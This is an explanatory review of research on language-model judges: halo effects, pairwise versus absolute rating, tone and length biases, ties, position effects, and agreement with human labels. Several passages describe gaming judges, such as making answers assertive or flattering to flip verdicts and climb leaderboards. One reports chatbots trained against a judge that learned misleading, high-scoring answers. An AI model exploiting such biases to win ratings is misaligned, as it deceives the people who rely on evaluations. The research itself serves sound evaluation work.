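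Those models graded one essay at a time, whereas *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied comparative judgements on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions for chatbots. Four judges, all old by now, compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, which suggests that the judges barely distinguished them. Some of this correlation could be real, because a better answer is often better in several respects, and the correlations are not between residuals.

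A single general impression also doesn't explain everything these judges did. If it drove the scores on every criterion, it should have driven the overall verdict too. Those scores explained about 74% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off.

Judges also keep some criteria separate. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on the same questions. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables behind many scores. Correctness, completeness and style were all strongly tied to one variable, with loadings of 0.81 to 0.84 (the maximum is 1). Conciseness had a loading of −0.10 on that variable and belonged mostly to another. GPT-4o therefore did not treat completeness and conciseness as two ends of one scale, even though they often conflict because a longer answer can cover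 more.

If a judge's scores on two criteria are correlated, the judge may be confusing the criteria, or the two good qualities may occur together. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this by damaging texts in one respect at a time. They took 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, damaged each in 18 ways, and had people confirm on a sample which criteria each kind of damage should affect.

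In one example, the original summary is about a man who wants to buy a tablet and hears that other brands are better than Apple. The damaged version is just as fluent but wrongly calls Apple the best brand. Errors of this kind lowered the scores GPT-3.5 gave for non-contradiction by an average of 3.68 points, as they should. But they also lowered its scores for fluency by 2.80 and for grammaticality by 2.78.

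Spelling mistakes lowered GPT-3.5's scores by 3.65 points for grammaticality, but also by 1.16 for coherence and 0.61 for informativeness, which are unrelated criteria. A judge that lets spelling affect informativeness scores might let it affect intelligence ratings too. This could have happened in the dialect experiment, where the AAVE tweets had less standard spelling than their SAE versions. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at penalizing the right criterion but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Both models are several generations old, so the effects may differ in size for current judges.

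The halo effect also appears in decisions outside grading. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) found an average halo effect of 0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1, across 20 models in managerial scenarios. That number measures a shift in decisions, so it can't be compared with a correlation between sub-scores.

### Rating one criterion at a time

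If a judge's earlier scores influence its later ones, one remedy is to score each criterion in a separate prompt. Sunkavalli tested this with the six cheaper models. On the same essays, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models showed a decrease. About half of the halo therefore seems to come from producing the scores together.

The other half may come from the models' default way of evaluating text. Hu and colleagues conclude that this default persists regardless of what the prompt asks about. In their tests on damaged texts, factual errors lowered the grammar scores even when the prompt asked only about grammar, and a prompt with no criterion produced a similar pattern. Explicitly telling the models to use only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently, and asking them to check their own evaluations did not reliably help either.

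Feuer and colleagues found that, in comparative judgements, rating each criterion separately changed the raw scores a lot but didn't change the chatbots' ranking. The format can therefore change how large a preference looks without changing which chatbot wins, so an unchanged ranking doesn't show whether the preferences shrank or grew.

Separating the criteria also doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judge essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and other texts that people had already labelled, covering 5,003 text-criterion pairs. The main runs used one criterion per prompt, and another set used the whole rubric at once.

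Rao and Callison-Burch compared these judges with decision models, which are cheaper, classifier-like systems that return probabilities without an explanation. They asked whether decision models can replace the usual judges, whether the two kinds make different mistakes, and whether combining them works better. The answers were the same with either method. In particular, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on every set of texts with graded criteria, so separate prompts did not remove their shared errors.

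This is compatible with the drop in halo that Sunkavalli measured, because a judge's mistakes on different criteria can become less correlated without becoming fewer. Rao and Callison-Burch still use one criterion per prompt as their main method, partly to avoid halo, and note that it raises the cost by much less than the number of extra prompts suggests. In the dialect experiment, this method would take twelve prompts for each pair of tweets instead of one, and a politeness score could no longer influence the rudeness score that follows it.

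## Planting an irrelevant feature in an answer

A judge asked about a single criterion can still be swayed by something unrelated to it, such as a confident tone when the only question is whether an answer follows instructions. Researchers can test for this by making the worse of two answers more attractive in an irrelevant way and checking whether the judge then prefers it. Jeong and colleagues used an existing set of such pairs, and Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers themselves. In both experiments, attractive features misled judges more often in pairwise choice than in absolute rating. Rounding explains only part of that difference.

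### Polished answers to the wrong instruction

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a test set that includes 319 adversarial pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction, and the other doesn't but tends to look better in some way, such as having a livelier tone. For 226 of the pairs, they found or generated a similar instruction that asks for something else, and used an answer to it as the wrong answer.

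Jeong and colleagues gave these pairs to five judges under both methods. In pairwise choice, the judge had to name a winner. In absolute rating, it scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher probability-weighted score won. Both prompts told the judge to prioritise following the instruction. Four of the judges also assessed ordinary answers from the MT-Bench question set, for which the researchers had 1,131 human judgements. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

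| Judge | Adversarial, absolute | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, absolute | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35% | 36.05% | 51.55% | 60.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.44% | 48.59% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 61.72% | 67.20% |
| GPT-4 | 82.76% | 77.74% | 54.64% | 67.90% |
| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 52.29% | 69.41% |

Absolute rating was more accurate than pairwise choice on the adversarial pairs, by 52 pairs for GPT-3.5 but only 6 for GPT-4o. Pairwise choice was more accurate on the ordinary pairs.

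Llama-3.1's pairwise score is in some doubt because another table in the paper lists it as 61.44%, the same as its absolute score. That table probably repeats the absolute score by mistake, since 48.59% appears in two other tables, one of which breaks the results down by type of pair.

GPT-3.5's 36% is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be random noise. But the way Zeng and colleagues selected the pairs made a low score likely. They collected eight pairwise verdicts on each candidate pair from judges based on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and dropped the pair if most verdicts were right. Nobody filtered the pairs by absolute ratings, so some of GPT-3.5's gap comes from the selection. The gap also shrank to 3.8 percentage points when Jeong and colleagues reworded the prompts.

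The selection did not involve the other judges, although they may share some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. All of them did worse in pairwise choice than in absolute rating. So did Prometheus 2, a small model trained specifically to judge, which got 39% right in pairwise choice and 49% in absolute rating.

Comparison didn't reduce accuracy on every kind of adversarial pair. In 47 pairs, the bad answer was a wrong or unhelpful response by GPT-4 to the actual instruction, rather than another model's response to a different instruction. On those pairs, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Prometheus 2 each got one or two more right in pairwise choice than in absolute rating, and GPT-4 did equally well with both. The sample is small, but it suggests that comparison does most harm when the wrong answer would be a good answer to some other request. The judge may then choose the text that is better in itself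 over the one the user asked for.

On the ordinary pairs, Jeong and colleagues used whole-number ratings, which put absolute rating at a disadvantage because two equal ratings count as an error whenever the person preferred one answer. They also tried probability-weighted scores on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench. Pairwise choice still led, by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.3 for GPT-3.5, so rounding isn't the only reason for its advantage on ordinary answers.

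Jeong and colleagues conclude that seeing both answers gives the judge useful context when neither answer is deceptive. But a judge that just gives more weight to polish when comparing answers would produce the same pattern. If polished answers are usually better, the extra weight helps on ordinary pairs and hurts on pairs where Zeng and colleagues deliberately made the polished answer wrong.

### Noticing a flaw and choosing the answer anyway

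A judge could pick the wrong answer because it fails to detect the flaw, or because it detects the flaw but gives it too little weight. To find out which, Jeong and colleagues had the judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. Two of the researchers then read the explanations for 100 adversarial pairs that the judge had got wrong. For 64 pairs, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it then chose.

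One of their examples is a request for a witty headline to summarise an article about a study that found eating spinach can increase intelligence. Answer A is "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" Answer B is "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" The human label marks A as the better answer. The judge praised A for its wordplay and concise summary, but objected that it doesn't mention the findings directly and might be less engaging than B. It called B engaging and clear about the benefit, though possibly exaggerated and too informal, and then chose B.

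This example is debatable. B makes a pun and also reports the finding, while A turns the finding into a question, so many readers would agree with the judge. A clearer case is an instruction to give an example of artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis and several more applications. The judge's prompt included a rule that answers should not contain more than the instruction requires, but GPT-3.5 chose the list because it was broader.

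The 64 cases suggest that the judge often gave a flaw too little weight, which fits a shift of weight better than the other three routes to amplification. However, the prompt required the judge to list weaknesses for both answers, so it may have named the right one without treating it as important. Jeong and colleagues also didn't read a matching sample of explanations for absolute ratings, so this check can't show whether the same flaw would have counted for more if the judge had seen the answer alone.

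### PRePair

Their remedy provides better evidence on that question. PRePair, short for "pointwise reasoning for pairwise evaluation", keeps the comparison but has the judge examine each answer alone beforehand. It has three steps:

1. The judge sees the instruction and answer A, and writes a short explanation that identifies any serious drawbacks. It gives no score.
2. In a separate run, the judge does the same for answer B.
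3. The judge sees both answers, followed by the two explanations as if it had just written them, and names the winner.

In the example about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 evaluated the list by itself and wrote that it went beyond the instruction by giving several examples. It identified no such problem in the vacuum cleaner answer, which it then chose.

PRePair might help only because the judge writes more before it decides. To test this, Jeong and colleagues ran a control, PRePair*, which uses the same format but lets the judge see both answers while it writes each explanation. The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

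| Judge | Plain pairwise choice | Explanations written with both answers in view | Explanations written separately (PRePair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.05% | 37.62% | 54.23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.75% | 43.26% | 53.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.59% | 61.44% | 70.84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.03% | 68.65% | 78.06% |
| GPT-4 | 77.74% | 78.37% | 80.88% |
| GPT-4o | 85.89% | 86.21% | 86.21% |

For GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, the control hardly helped, but writing the explanations separately added another 9 to 17 percentage points. For Llama-3.1, more than half the gain came from the format alone. GPT-4o did no better with separate explanations than with the control. Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48%, the average of the six judges' relative gains. In percentage points, the average gain is 11.1.

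PRePair still ends in a forced choice with both answers in view, but it was about as accurate as absolute rating for the four OpenAI models and more accurate for Llama-3.1. The forced choice therefore can't explain why plain pairwise choice was so inaccurate. For the weaker judges, the errors seem to arise earlier, when the judge assesses one answer while looking at the other.

GPT-3.5 also did better at direct comparison when it first wrote a list of criteria for the particular instruction. It got 53.92% right, almost the same as with PRePair, and adding the criteria to PRePair raised the figure to 58.31%. Keeping a judge focused on what the user asked for may therefore also make it less likely to favor an answer for its polish.

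PRePair requires two extra runs per pair, but the explanations can be reused, so ranking 100 answers by comparing every pair takes only 100 explanations. It also makes each comparison prompt longer. On ordinary answers, PRePair left the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o about the same and lowered that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points.

### Rewriting an answer in a different tone

In LLMBar, the wrong answer can differ from the right one in many ways, so the results don't show which feature made the judge prefer it. Tripathi and colleagues tried to change only the tone of an answer. They told a model to rewrite answers to sound assertive, wordy or flattering without altering the facts or correcting any errors.

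One MT-Bench question describes people getting on and off a bus and asks how many boarded at the terminal. The correct answer is 38, but one chatbot answered 15. The assertive version of this answer says it is "indisputable" that 15 people boarded. The wordy version mentions a meticulous examination and an "initial embarkation" of 15 individuals. The flattering version thanks the user for sharing such an interesting problem, then also gives 15.

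Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer and ran the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. They also measured ties on a different set of answers, which all followed their formatting rules. The flip rates in the table are averages over the three tones.

| Judge | Flips, absolute | Flips, pairwise | Ties, absolute | Ties, pairwise |
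|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Across the judges, preferences flipped in about 35% of pairwise choices and 9% of absolute ratings. In pairwise choice, the larger Llama model flipped more often than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model flipped less often, so larger size didn't consistently reduce flipping.

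It's less clear that tone caused all of these flips. The assertive, wordy and flattering versions flipped almost identical shares of pairwise choices (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), which would be a coincidence if each tone had its own appeal. The judges may have liked o3-mini's writing whatever its tone, since some of the original answers came from much weaker models such as Alpaca-13B. Having o3-mini paraphrase the losing answers in a neutral tone would show how many preferences flip without any planted feature.

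### What ties and rounding can explain

The tie rates come from 400 prompts, each combining a question with three formatting rules that a program can check. In one prompt, the question is whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year, and the answer must avoid the words "yes" and "no", use bullet points and contain more than five capitalised words. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed every rule, then rewrote it in each tone without breaking any. The judges had to assess only whether the answers followed the rules, so a tie was the correct verdict.

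The judges could declare a tie in pairwise choice but rarely did. In absolute rating, they gave the two answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. At first sight, the absolute ratings seem right, and the comparisons seem to show a difference that didn't exist.

However, Tripathi and colleagues describe their ratings as probability-weighted scores, and two different texts would almost never get exactly the same weighted score. They must have rounded the scores or used the most likely rating when counting ties. The ties could then hide the same slight preference for confidence that decides the pairwise choices.

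The scale also ends at 7. An answer that follows every rule should already get a 7, so an attractive tone can't raise its rating. The same problem can arise on a longer scale. In Yagubyan's experiment, where judges picked winners despite tiny differences in ratings, the two sides' answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

If Tripathi and colleagues also rounded the ratings when they counted flips, the 9% is too low for a fair comparison. Suppose two answers have underlying scores of 5.7 and 5.3, which round to 6 and 5. Rewriting the losing answer in a confident tone adds half a point, raising its score to 5.8. The preference then flips in pairwise choice, but in absolute rating both answers get a 6 and tie, even though the tone had the same effect on the judge. Pairs that start with tied ratings are also a problem, because they have no losing answer to rewrite.

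Rounding could therefore account for most of the difference in tie rates and some of the difference in flips. Comparing the unrounded scores would show how much. Rounding matters less for Jeong and colleagues' adversarial pairs, because their weighted scores could reflect small preferences and absolute rating still did better.

### Confident answers that break the rules

Tripathi and colleagues' most convincing test uses, for each prompt, one good answer that follows all three formatting rules and bad answers that break one, two or all three. The two larger judges either compared the good answer with each bad one or rated each answer. Tripathi and colleagues then repeated the test with assertive versions of the bad answers and the same good answer.

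With neutral wording, the judges usually identified the good answer under both methods, especially when the bad answer broke more rules. When the bad answer sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, most of all when that answer broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of absolute rating barely changed.

Forcing a choice between tied answers can't explain this result. A judge with no real preference that has to pick a winner will be right about half the time, whether or not the bad answer sounds confident. If the absolute ratings put the good answer ahead even when the bad one sounds confident, the judge prefers the good answer overall. Less noise or a stretched scale can't reverse that preference, so a judge that picks the confident answer in pairwise choice must be giving confidence more weight, or rule-breaking less, than it does when it rates the answers separately.

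Rounding doesn't make the alternative explanation work either. It can hide a small lead, but it doesn't tend to rank the good answer first. The test is therefore stronger evidence of distortion than the 35% flip rate, where no program can determine which answer should win.

Tripathi and colleagues used only one planted tone and two judges for this part of the experiment. Some answers may also not break as many rules as they were labelled as breaking. In one example, an advertisement for a portable camera must use up to four capitalised words for emphasis, be enclosed in double quotation marks and include the word "innovative". As printed, the neutral answer that should break two rules has the quotation marks and the required word, so it breaks only one. The assertive answer at the same level also leaves out "innovative", so it follows the rules less closely than the neutral one. A mistake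 like this can't explain why judges moved towards the assertive answers, since it should have made those answers less attractive.

### Climbing a leaderboard with style

A developer who knows that judges like confidence could make a chatbot sound more confident instead of making it better. Tripathi and colleagues simulated this using six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench. They ranked the chatbots by Elo score, which goes up with wins and down with losses, once using pairwise choices and once using winners derived from absolute ratings. Then they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and ranked all six again.

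GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably in the pairwise ranking, although the rewriting was not supposed to change the content of their answers. The ranking from absolute ratings shifted less. Style can improve a chatbot's position on a leaderboard based on pairwise choices, at least with these judges.

The evidence that absolute ratings make a better leaderboard is weaker. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the bottom three chatbots under each method, but the two groups were different. The bottom three in the absolute ranking were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. That ranking placed GPT-4 below Alpaca-13B, a far less capable model, so it may be hard to manipulate but isn't very useful. Testing the same rewrites of the same three chatbots' answers under both methods would separate resistance to style from the effect of a poor initial ranking.

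### Louder speech and longer pauses

Most of the judges in these two studies are now several generations old. In a newer experiment on speech, *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) planted features and used both methods. They tested six judges of recording quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made clips louder, added silence at the beginning and end, or used a longer sentence with the same meaning. Five of the judges could compare two clips, and a tie counted as half a win. The table gives some of the results.

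| Change to the clip | Judge | Change in absolute rating | Share of wins for the changed clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | SQ-LLM | 0.00 | 59% |
| 6 decibels louder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.19 (not significant) | 62% |
| 1 second of silence at each end | UniSRM | +0.01 (not significant) | 7% |
| 1 second of silence at each end | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.49 | 51% |

All five judges slightly favoured the louder clip in pairwise choice. SQ-LLM had given the louder clips exactly the same ratings as the originals, probably because it rates in whole numbers from 1 to 5. The difference between rating and comparing was more extreme for UniSRM, which gave 86% of the clips with added silence the same rating as the original but almost always rejected them when it compared the two versions.

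Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse, rating clips with added silence about half a point higher on a ten-point scale but showing no preference when given both versions together. UniSRM also gave angry speech lower absolute ratings but was close to neutral about it in pairwise choice. A planted feature can therefore have more influence under absolute prompting, which neither text experiment suggested.

Huo and colleagues asked people to compare some of the same clips, which helps show when a preference is peculiar to the judges. People also preferred the louder clip, 61% of the time. They chose the longer sentence 55% of the time, close to an even split, while the five judges averaged 71%. Length alone didn't explain the judges' preference, because they didn't favour short sentences lengthened with silence or repeated speech. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence it lowered its preference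 for longer sentences only from 70.1% to 69.5%.

For some judges, the order in which the answers appeared mattered more than any of these features. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared emotional and neutral speech, its average preference differed by 0.68 between the two orders, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Huo and colleagues averaged the two orders before calculating the results, so the order effect didn't create the preferences in the table.

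### Does the gap close in stronger judges?

In Jeong and colleagues' results, the gap between pairwise choice and absolute rating fell from 16.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 1.9 for GPT-4o. Part of this apparent improvement with better judges comes from the selection of pairs that GPT-3.5 found hard, and part from GPT-4o making few errors of any kind. The relative difference in errors falls less steadily. Pairwise choice produced 34% more errors than absolute rating for GPT-3.5, 46% more for GPT-4o-mini, 29% more for GPT-4 and 15% more for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o stands out, and its 15% amounts to six pairs, which could easily be chance.

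Recent judges appear less biased by length, the most common planted feature. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in pairwise choice on MT-Bench and found that all had a very small bias towards longer answers, below 0.011 on their measure. That is about a tenth of the effects in studies from 2023. They warn that the result could change with another task or rubric. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) varied wordiness independently of quality and estimated the length bias of fifteen judges. The frontier models were nearly neutral on length, and correcting their verdicts for it made little difference.

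In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The extra words may have contained useful information, so the figure doesn't measure bias alone.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of padding from that of content. Three of its five judges preferred answers with added filler, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter version and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five correctly chose the longer one in at least 88% of cases. The bias evidently depends on which model is the judge, as well as on the model's generation.

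Reasoning before the verdict may help too. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers with a verifiable winner, had a model lengthen the worse answer, and checked whether the judge's verdict stayed the same. Qwen3-4B was consistent in 83% of cases with its reasoning mode on and 74% when it answered directly. On difficult chat questions, reasoning raised consistency from 59% to 72%, so more than a quarter of those verdicts still changed. But Jeong and colleagues' judges gained little or nothing from giving a brief explanation before choosing, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o became less accurate. This may be because those models had no special training in reasoning.

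A small length bias in pairwise choice means that comparison probably isn't amplifying that bias much. It is much weaker evidence about bias toward confidence or flattery, and these measurements don't include matching absolute ratings. Finding out whether the gap between pairwise and absolute judgments has closed would require repeating the test on current reasoning models with assertive, rule-breaking answers, using both methods and unrounded scores.

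Absolute rating would not be safe from manipulation even if the gap persists. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), chatbots trained against a reasoning judge learned to give misleading answers that scored well on a leaderboard, whether the judge rated answers separately or compared them.

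## Tests against human labels and known answers

Researchers designed most of the pairs with planted features to mislead a judge, so those results don't show how well comparison works on ordinary answers that differ in quality. Testing that requires an outside standard, such as human preferences or an answer key. When checked against such standards, separate ratings often miss differences that comparison finds, partly because of how researchers extract the ratings from the model's output.

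### Ratings that bunch together and change between runs

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judges rate a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, rating every answer ten times. The ratings bunched near the top. On a ten-point scale, preferred answers often scored above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically to judge, also gave rejected answers averages between 7 and 8.

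The ratings also changed between runs. The most consistent judges gave an answer its most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40% to 50%. If an answer gets its most common rating in 75% of runs, two runs will agree on it at most 62.5% of the time.

Girrbach and colleagues report how often the preferred answer scored higher and how often it scored at least as high. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the share of ties. The table shows these results for two judges on both scales the researchers tried.

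| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer ahead | Tied | Rejected answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-point scale reduced ties for both judges. Judged against GPT-4's preferences rather than people's, most of Llama's additional verdicts were right, but only about half of InternLM's were, which is no better than chance. A tie can therefore hide a real ability to tell two answers apart, or it can correctly indicate that the judge has none.

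Ties are a problem when the judge has to pick an answer to show to a user. In Landesberg's data, using GPT-5's separate ratings to choose between two answers achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random pick, while direct comparison achieved 61.2%. The data include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raise both figures. Landesberg warns that direct comparison did not always do better in stricter tests with four answers per prompt.

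How much comparison helps also depends on what the judge is assessing. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two judges assess six candidate replies to each of 300 situations. For two traits abbreviated as H and E, the judges' assessments correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies and 0.36 when they scored them separately. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging about seven separate scores per reply, but fewer than two comparisons. Comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time, against 63% to 69% for separate scores. But separate scores for quality were much more reliable than those for H and E, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.78.

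Pairwise choices also change between runs. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times, in random order, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. On one reasoning question, 56% did. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and a choice has fewer possible outcomes than a ten-point rating, so these numbers don't show which method is more consistent.

### Averaging over the possible scores

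Probability-weighted scores can recover slight preferences that a written score does not show. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared them with the judge's most likely score or verdict across four judges and several prompt formats, and found that weighting was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, with a tie counting as half right. The ratings come from prompts that asked for no explanation. For pairwise choice, the table uses the better result from prompts with and without an explanation, because the smaller judges needed the explanation.

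| Judge | Absolute, most likely score | Absolute, weighted score | Joint rating, weighted scores | Pairwise choice, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |

For GPT-4o without explanations, pairwise choice was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than absolute rating when both used the most likely output, but only 2.5 points more accurate when both used weighted outputs. More than half of the larger gap therefore came from how the researchers turned the model's outputs into scores. For the three smaller judges, weighted absolute ratings were more accurate than either kind of comparison. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that only a more capable judge can make good use of the second answer.

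Asking for an explanation first reduces the benefit of weighting, because the judge then tends to put most of its probability on a single score. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. Removing the explanation improved weighted absolute ratings by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges, but improved the most likely scores by only 1.4 points.

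Girrbach and colleagues also found that weighting matched or improved on ordinary ratings, by up to 5 points in average accuracy. For some judges, the output probabilities were a poor guide, and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations did better. This means that even without a second answer to compare, the model must have contained information about quality that its written rating didn't show.

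### Ranking models without the answer key

Known answers let researchers check pairwise choices without relying on anyone's taste. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks with answer keys, including graduate-level science questions, school mathematics and the short factual questions of SimpleQA. They removed the options from multiple-choice benchmarks so that models had to write an answer. They then ranked 10 to 27 models by accuracy on each benchmark.

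For the second ranking, a judge without the answer key compared two models' answers to a question and chose the one it was more confident was correct. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a strength score for each model. As a baseline, the judge also marked each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The table uses Kendall's tau to show how closely each ranking matched the accuracy ranking. Tau is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Identical rankings get 1, and a random ranking gets about 0.

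| Judge | Average of five benchmarks, choices | Average of five benchmarks, separate marks | SimpleQA, choices | SimpleQA, separate marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, choices put about 90% of model pairs in the right order. This judge's tau averaged above 0.79 across benchmarks but was only 0.56 on SimpleQA. The conference slides by Remeli and Hardt list the average as a tau above 0.79 for "all benchmarks".

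On average, the two methods were about equally good for the first three judges. Side-by-side choices had the clearest advantage when the judge was weak, as with gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, where it could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. A judge that can't answer a question may still be able to identify the less plausible of two answers.

However, the SimpleQA comparison is not quite like for like, because Remeli and Hardt left out pairs in which a model had declined to answer but included those replies in the separate marks. phi-4 marked 77% of them as incorrect, which penalised cautious models, even though the accuracy ranking counted only attempted questions. Its tau of −0.48 is therefore weak evidence of how well it could assess actual answers. gemma-3-27b-it marked 91% of attempted answers as correct, but it did better because most of its few "incorrect" marks went to the least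 accurate models.

In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to decide on something other than correctness. When only these pairs were used, tau fell just from 0.80 to 0.68. One reason it stayed this high is that weaker models more often fail to stop after answering and repeat themselves, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. They tested its effect by adding repetition to answers, with o3 as the judge. The chance that o3 chose answer A was 65% originally, 29% with repetition added to A, and 81% with repetition added to B.

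When exactly one answer was right, the same change had no clear effect, but with only 108 such pairs, the result doesn't rule out a moderate one. It suggests that an irrelevant feature may decide a comparison mainly when both answers are equally correct. Tripathi and colleagues' results are a counterexample, since confident answers misled judges even when those answers broke rules that a program could check.

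A judge can rank two chatbots correctly but get the size of the difference wrong. Suppose chatbots A and B answer the same 100 questions. Only A is right on 23, only B is right on 19, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 58. If the judge always picks the only right answer and splits the other 58 evenly, A wins 52 comparisons. If it picks A in all 58 because it prefers A's style, A wins 81. A still ranks first, but its four-point lead in accuracy has become a 62-point lead in wins. If the judge prefers B's style instead, A wins only 23, and the ranking is wrong.

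Remeli and Hardt also found that the Bradley-Terry strengths rose almost linearly with accuracy, so comparison probably didn't greatly exaggerate a few differences and leave the others alone. But the correlation would be the same if comparison had doubled every difference.

Adjusting for length, formatting and a judge's preference for its own model family made little difference to the rankings. Remeli and Hardt had removed models with nearly equal accuracy, which made the rankings somewhat easier to recover, but adding such models back on the mathematics benchmark lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. They did not test models optimised to win comparisons, the case in which style is most likely to distort a leaderboard.

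### When comparison misses a clear difference

Comparison can also miss a large difference. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models judge how well passages answered search queries. Human assessors had already graded the passages from 0 to 3. The models saw each pair of passages in both orders and had to choose the more relevant one each time. Yu and colleagues counted contradictory choices as a tie.

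The reported share of contradictions ranged from 24% to 45%, depending on the judge and the year of the data. The 24% is probably a misprint for 30%, because that judge's shares of right, wrong and tied pairs otherwise add up to only 94%. Even when one passage had the top grade for its query and the other was irrelevant, the judges contradicted themselves on nearly a third of pairs.

When the judges gave the same verdict in both orders, they chose the better passage 85% to 93% of the time. They chose the worse passage in both orders in only 4% to 10% of all pairs. So they rarely preferred irrelevant text, and their main problem was that position often outweighed relevance.

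Averaging the probabilities from the two orders wouldn't have helped much. In about three quarters of the contradictory cases, the judge put more than 95% probability on its choice both times. If it gives 96% to whichever passage comes first, each passage averages 50% across the two orders.

Many of the contradictory verdicts here involved an excellent passage and a useless one. Brocai and Becker's argument that inconsistent verdicts often matter little for a ranking, because they occur mostly in pairs that are close anyway, therefore applies less well. Larger judges may do better.

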